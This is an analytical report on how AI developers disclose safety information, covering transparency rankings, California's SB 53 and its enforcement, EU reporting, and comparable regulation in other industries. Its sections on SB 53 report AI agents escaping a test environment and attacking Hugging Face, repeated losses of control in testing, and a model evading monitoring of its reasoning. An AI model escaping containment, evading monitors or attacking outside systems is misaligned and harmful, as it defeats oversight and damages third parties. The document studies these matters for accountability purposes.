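But Amazon is also in this group and scored only 39, less than Anthropic or Google. Business customers can get answers privately. Some developers said they told customers more than they could tell the public, and one company declined to take part in 2025 because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that serves businesses.

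With only 13 companies, these explanations are hard to separate. The spread of scores shows that no single incentive decides how much every company discloses, but companies could still face different incentives. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. A company spending far more to compete for the most capable model may have more to lose by revealing its methods, and Google cited protecting trade secrets as a reason for withholding its computing figures.

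The large developers' scores are also closer together than we would expect if disclosure depended only on each company's choices. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies have an incentive to avoid a very low score but little to gain from a very high one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

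Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These are the grades for information sharing, with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for comparison:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D- | D+ | Yes |
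| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | No |
| xAI | C | D | No |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | D- | No |

Six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean they disclosed less, because the panel had gained a member and the reviewers had no fixed weights to follow.

The category's name is also a little misleading. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a chatbot) and how it reports serious incidents, but none directly measures whether its system cards are complete. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another covers whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, so a company could publish everything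 it knows and still lose credit for opposing that policy.

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, with the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its website. Its reviewers are independent, but the institute chose them, the indicators and the evidence they saw. It also published that evidence, so readers can check it and reach their own conclusions.

Participation in the survey has stalled. In the institute's December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called responses from five leading companies a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had responded before, was not among them.

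The four companies that reviewers criticised for weakening or dropping promises to pause were the four highest-ranked, so a high ranking didn't stop them. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66.

There may be a reasonable explanation, since the reviewers thought Anthropic's new framework was the most detailed among the nine companies and gave it credit for including outside review. Still, a company that cares mainly about its grade would learn that it can drop a major promise if it improves enough of the rest.

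### Pressure, or companies that were already willing?

In the 2025 transparency index, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54, while the six whose information the researchers gathered themselves averaged 25. Writing a report may have prompted the first group to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to write one.

Wan and colleagues offer a partial test of whether companies that submitted reports were already more open. Six indicators depend on something that is public by nature, such as a model's weights or its terms of use, so writing a report shouldn't help a company score on them. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, while the others averaged 3.5, so the first group was more open to begin with. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in full scores, which suggests that taking part also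 helped. But every company got at least two of the six points, so the test may understate how different the groups already were.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the 2024 scores of the eight developers they had also ranked in 2023 with those of six they had not. The first group averaged about 58 and the second 57.5. If embarrassment about the 2023 ranking had driven the improvement, the first group should have been well ahead. However, all 14 had the same questions, and the six newcomers had volunteered. The invitation to take part and the specific questions probably did more to increase disclosure than the earlier scores.

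Public criticism seems to have worked better on face-recognition software. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 audit that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, all three had reduced the differences considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had differences about as large as the other three had in 2017.

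That is good evidence that naming companies can change their behaviour, because companies the audit didn't name serve as a comparison. But the auditors measured how well a product worked, which outsiders could test again without the company's help. It is harder for outsiders to check a company that publishes a vague safety report.

Rankings of company policies also provide some evidence. A researcher named Kogen studied the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which scored 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She reviewed internal project documents, interviewed people at 11 of the companies and at 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence.

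The transparency index has prompted disclosure on at least one sensitive subject. Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence of how companies protected model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and some did so for the first time because the index's researchers had asked. Anthropic and Google both received the index's point for this disclosure, although they cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

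Press coverage is harder to credit with a particular disclosure. Google published a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after weeks of criticism, but it had already said a report was coming.

A ranking also has little influence on companies that refuse to take part. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports to the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and all seven that submitted in 2025 had done so before. One company that didn't submit said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

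The researchers scored six companies that didn't take part, including xAI and Mistral, which makes refusing less attractive. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got no score. A company that expects to do badly may be better off with no score than with a low one.

### More words or more information?

A company can raise its score by answering the easiest questions. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluating their models for unintentional harm and four for intentional misuse. The researchers also said that they usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and that a company could earn a point by clearly stating that it did not share certain information.

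The rules became stricter in 2025, when companies were also asked for self-contained answers and given examples. The answers got longer and easier to compare. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples, which shows how closely a company can prepare for this kind of test. That isn't necessarily bad, because IBM still had to supply real figures.

Some of the extra text contained little information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry was a stock statement that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30, sometimes with a specific reason, which is more useful than a blank entry.

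The total score is also a poor guide to risk documentation, because most of the indicators are about other things. Ten of the 2025 indicators cover risks and the safeguards built into a model:

| Company | Points for risks and safeguards, out of 10 | Total score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 35 |
| AI21 Labs | 6 | 66 |
| Amazon | 5 | 39 |
| Writer | 4 | 72 |
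| Google | 3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 32 |
| Meta | 1 | 31 |
| Mistral | 1 | 18 |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, xAI | 0 | 26, 14, 14 |

OpenAI has less than half of Writer's total but does much better on risks and safeguards. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results when they released the model. A company could gain many points by disclosing its energy use or data sources without disclosing anything more about risks.

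A company can earn a point for risk testing even if its tests are weak. IBM reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven kinds of harmful content, where higher is better. Readers can compare those scores with the next model's, but the index doesn't measure whether the test questions were hard enough to reveal a serious problem. Still, IBM was the only company to publish enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

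### Do the most candid companies get the most criticism?

OpenAI was the only company in the 2026 safety index to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said the tests had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The reviewers criticised this, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company. Other developers may also finish testing this late, but they had not disclosed their timing, so the reviewers had no statement from them to criticise.

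The criticism was fair, since a model can cause harm inside a company before its release. The admission doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's ranking much. OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute said OpenAI led the category.

Anthropic, which came first overall, got one of the harshest headlines. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted its rank with reports linking its technology to an attack on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the system had been used. The article is weak evidence that companies are penalised for candour, because the reported link came from the Washington Post, not from anything Anthropic had published about its models. But it shows that a high rank can make bad news about a company more newsworthy.

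In the index, withholding information hurt a company's grade more than disclosing it did. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess on risk testing, and all four got an F.

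## What has changed where the law requires publication?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Outsiders can now hold these companies to a deadline and a set of rules. But each company still writes most of its own rules, and a watchdog has already accused OpenAI twice of breaking them.

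### Who has to publish what

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
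|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts with each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
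| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its framework |
| Fine for a violation | None in this law | Up to $1 million |

A smaller developer that publishes nothing would break the law, but the section on fines covers only large ones.

SB 53 covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore comply fully without publishing anything about bias, privacy or energy use, which release reports already covered poorly.

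A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The list overlaps with METR's nine common elements but omits conditions for halting development or a release.

The law also lets each company decide what its document contains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for SB 53 and similar laws, covers outside assessment by stating that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which doesn't commit OpenAI to hiring anyone.

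A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses much of Stelling and colleagues' complaint about companies that weakened their frameworks without clearly saying why. But 30 days is long enough for a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change afterwards.

### Which excuses still work?

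The report on a new model is due by the time the model is released. A model card published three weeks later, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be late.

Calling a model "experimental" shouldn't exempt a company from the publication requirement. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to anyone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for a few trusted testers might qualify for that exception, but a chatbot open to millions of people wouldn't.

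The law is less clear about when an update needs a report. It requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each company sets its own criteria for that in its framework. A developer could also argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that a model isn't a frontier model. It would now have to show that training the model took no more than 10^26 operations, which is a clearer test than comparing benchmark scores. But many developers keep their computing figures private, so outsiders often can't check.

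California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### What a company can leave out

A developer can redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds are narrower than those in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the grounds for redaction allow. It must also keep the original for five years, which means a court could later check whether the redaction was justified.

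Because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, a company can often omit an awkward detail without redacting anything. The main limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Without that exception, a company that discovered a mistake in an old report would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. But a company that reads a vague rule in its own favour can also claim good faith.

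Some of the required documents never become public. When a large developer assesses catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model, including one it hasn't released, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so readers can't compare them with what the company publishes.

Employees may be the only people who can tell that a company skipped a test. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous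 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a blank section would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### How much is $1 million?

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

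Even a company that only just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million a year, would take in enough to cover the fine in less than 18 hours. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major launch. A lawsuit could do more, because it would bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

The Midas Project made its first accusation within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project thought this rating required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards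 in place.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because it read the requirement as covering only models that could also work on their own for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in substitute tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

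The second argument is hard to rebut because SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy first. Instead, it used the safety report for the model that raised the question to explain what it had meant.

OpenAI's good faith might not settle the matter either. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework, which is a separate violation. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, though several outsiders, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

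Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For three of them, OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger. These are the tiers for loss of control, in simplified form:

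- **Tier 1:** The model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where someone prompts it heavily.
- **Tier 2:** It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

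In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It called that framework the foundation of its safety work and described the newer document as explaining how its practices meet particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control.

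OpenAI reported in the Astra card that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

The first finding sounds like part of the description of Tier 2, but it doesn't show that Astra belongs there. A Tier 2 model has to reliably evade several kinds of detection and work at the level of an expert. If OpenAI had published a tier, readers would know how the company weighed this evidence.

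The framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. The company committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promised to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but didn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.

However, SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, that looks like a result it should have reported. If it didn't, it would need to reconcile that with its framework, which says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. The second accusation therefore seems at least as serious as the first, even though nobody has pointed to a promise to publish the tiers.

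The law also doesn't explain how to count violations. A court could count three, one for each incomplete report, or nine, one for each missing tier across the three models and the three categories that have tiers. The maximum fine would be $3 million under the first count and $9 million under the second, which is about four hours of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

### What officials did next

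California has since sued OpenAI, but over a different event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state opened an investigation in September and that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into OpenAI and other developers. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

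California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state may have chosen those laws because it wants a court to order OpenAI to change its behaviour, and the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

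The attack also might not have met either of two tests in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, even though it involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state accuses OpenAI of failures that SB 53 was meant to prevent. It alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused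 to give details of every incident it knew about.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to find out what a developer knows.

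Private groups can't sue for SB 53's fines, but they can try suing under other laws. Four advocacy groups did so in November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Much of their opening argument consists of the companies' own warnings, including a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from advanced AI and Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

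This is the legal risk of candour that companies worry about. But most of the quotations in that opening come from interviews, blog posts and a stock market filing, so publishing safety reports with less detail wouldn't have prevented the suit.

### One policy for the law and another for everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one safety policy to comply with the law and an older, voluntary one that contains more of the company's specific promises. Anthropic published its compliance policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect.

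| Document | Purpose | Danger levels | What follows at a given level | Fine under SB 53 for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 | Risk tiers | No binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own safety rules | Capability thresholds | Existing safeguards stay in place, with a delay only in certain cases | No |
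| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU's code of practice | Three tiers in three of four categories | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company's own safety rules | Ratings such as "High" and "Critical" | Particular safeguards, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about when they apply | Apparently not since May 2026 |

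In both pairs, the document backed by a fine is vaguer about consequences. OpenAI's legal framework prohibits deploying a model with unacceptable risk, but it lets the company decide what is acceptable and doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. The regular Risk Reports in Anthropic's voluntary policy also go well beyond the public summary that the law requires with each new model.

OpenAI gives sensible reasons for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework is supposed to change as the science improves, and it may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. It can also cover models that SB 53 misses, because it doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used. The legal document has to cover subjects that regulators chose, such as harmful manipulation, which OpenAI says it is only beginning to learn how to assess.

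A company may also experiment more freely in a voluntary policy. If every sentence could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones, and readers would learn less about what the company hopes to do.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, sees the split between Anthropic's scaling policy and its compliance framework as a way to minimise legal commitments. She points out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but chose not to submit its scaling policy under it. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the compliance framework because it designed the framework to be easy to pass.

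Both arguments can be true, because SB 53 rewards vague promises. The law punishes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum standard for most of what the framework promises. The more specific a promise is, the easier it is for the attorney general to show that the company broke it, so a company can lower its legal risk by writing "appropriate safeguards" instead of naming specific ones.

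The split also matters when a company changes a commitment. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, so the 30-day rule presumably didn't apply when the company dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic explained the change anyway, but another company could make a similar change without saying anything.

SB 53 applies to voluntary policies to some extent, because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A company can abandon a voluntary safeguard but can't claim it is still in place. OpenAI has separated its legally required framework from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but it writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. A prosecutor could therefore argue that parts of the Preparedness Framework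 are binding too.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of prescribed rules is a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't think the companies should write them alone.

### Europe's private reports

Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice submit a safety report on each of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to publish it in full. OpenAI describes its published legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as a summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework.

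| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the detailed risk report | The public gets a summary; the state gets a private summary on internal use | The regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of yearly sales |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The European Commission |
| Known action by early December 2026 | A suit against OpenAI under other laws | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |

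For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

A company can tell a regulator about a weakness that attackers could exploit if it were public, so European reports may well be franker than published ones. But outsiders never see those reports, so they can't count how many are late or incomplete and have to trust the AI Office to notice and act.

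Keeping a European report current also takes a lot of judgment, as OpenAI's framework shows. The company decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but people may keep using it.

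The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and its first targets may be OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. In October, it asked both companies about agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, including whether any victims were in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

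These cases might also test the rules on risk assessment. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers had already disputed how far the Act reaches by the time the inquiries became public. If the exemption covers the tests, much of the danger from unreleased models may fall outside the European rules.

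Other American states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Illinois has adopted a similar law. A developer could satisfy several states with one document, and OpenAI wrote its framework to meet "various frontier AI laws". This saves effort, but a vague framework could become the standard text in all those states.

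### The first year in California

SB 53 probably hasn't led to many new safety frameworks. According to its preamble, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. Most of the companies that broke their Seoul promises are based outside the United States, and some may be too small for the law's main duties to apply. The law's main effect on whether frameworks exist is that the companies it covers can no longer withdraw one or let it lapse without risking a fine.

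Timing has improved since spring 2025, but SB 53 doesn't explain all of the improvement. Google published its reports on Gemini 3 Pro in the month of the launch, November 2025, before the law took effect. Delays have also continued since then. In February 2026, with the law in force, Google released Deep Think a week before publishing its report. That report was late under SB 53 if the underlying model used enough computing power and counted as new or substantially modified. The Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5 raises a similar question about SpaceXAI.

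The law's effect on quality is the least encouraging part of the record. OpenAI published long system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, but readers couldn't find the tiers from its legal framework in them. The more useful information, including Astra's "critical" cyber rating, came from the voluntary Preparedness Framework. This partly shows that OpenAI discloses more than the law requires, but it also makes compliance harder to check.

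*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. So far California relies more on trust than on verification, because the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports but has no power under SB 53 to test a model or inspect a company. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

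No court has yet ruled on the accusations about GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers, so it is not yet clear whether a company can defend itself by calling its own wording ambiguous, or whether a missing tier makes a report incomplete. It is also unclear how long the law will last in its present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

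The first official reports under SB 53 are due from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures, both in anonymised and aggregated form. Neither has to count late, incomplete or missing safety reports, so outsiders will still have to do that.

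## What would make a self-assessment binding?

A self-assessment is binding when someone other than its author can detect a failure and penalize it. AI rules are too new to show which arrangements achieve that, but some rules in other industries are old enough for researchers to check who obeyed them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and process safety, and report their own progress to the association. Nobody from outside checked these reports, and the association didn't expel members that fell behind.

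King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the government's public data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would be expected to pollute, then compared each company with that estimate. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

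Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI developer might work honestly to prevent theft of its models without outside pressure, but be less careful about harm to people who aren't its customers.

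From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. The studies above cover only the years before that. There is less research on the certified programme, and it hasn't settled whether certification helped. Certifiers look mainly at a company's management system, so a company can pass without cutting its emissions.

### Clinical trials and the unused fine

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are normally due a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. A sponsor that misses the deadline can be fined more than $10,000 a day, which could add up to over $3.6 million for a trial that is a year late.

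DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of the trials on time and for 63.8% at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which suggests that it helps to have staff whose job is to file the paperwork.

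The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone by the time of the study. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Most sponsors submitted their results after receiving a preliminary letter, so the threat of a fine may work if the FDA makes it often enough.

Compliance had improved even without fines. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that sponsors had reported results within a year for only 13.4% of an earlier group of trials. In 2017 the government clarified which trials the law covers, and DeVito and colleagues' research group began publishing a running list of overdue trials. The two studies selected trials differently, so we can't attribute the whole increase to these changes.

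### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score job candidates may need an independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before it uses the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

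For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Many could also argue that their software isn't covered, because the city's rules apply only if the score substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give other factors at least as much weight as the score, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

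The city's enforcement was weak too. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

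### Four conditions

The cases suggest that four things make an assessment hard to avoid: a clear trigger for the duty, a public list of who must do what, an outside check, and a penalty that is enforced.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Clinical trials | New York hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Yes, membership | Yes, especially since 2017 | No, the employer judges whether its tool is covered |
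| Public list of who owes what | Members only, not their progress | Yes, trial by trial | No |
| Outside check | No | Partly, since anyone can see a missing result | Yes, but the employer hires the auditor |
| Penalty in use | No | No fines by 2020 | Rarely, if at all |
| Outcome | No faster cut in pollution | 41% reported on time | Audits found for 5% of employers |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the New York figure includes employers that weren't required to disclose anything. We also can't tell from three cases how much each condition contributes. But the clinical-trial rule came closest to meeting all four conditions, and it is the only one of the three that lets outsiders calculate a proper disclosure rate. The British government's register of algorithmic tools fits the same pattern, since it grew much faster once publication became mandatory and officials tied it to funding.

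### No report, no launch

A simple rule would bar developers from releasing a model until its safety report exists. California already requires the report by release, but a company that misses the deadline can still launch and risk a fine. To enforce the rule, an official would need the power to block a release. The official would only have to check that the report exists and has every required section, not judge whether the model is safe.

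A rule requiring the report by the time of release would prevent late publication, such as Google's three-week gap with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also give companies more reason to call a new model a preview or a minor update, so it would have to define a release by who can use the model. It would not cover models used only internally. A company in a hurry could also publish a thin report, so the rule would work best with a fixed list of contents.

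The US government has moved towards checking AI models before release, but these checks don't give it the power to block a release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can examine advanced models for up to a month before their release. Developers can decide whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration reportedly finished the resulting framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether companies are following it.

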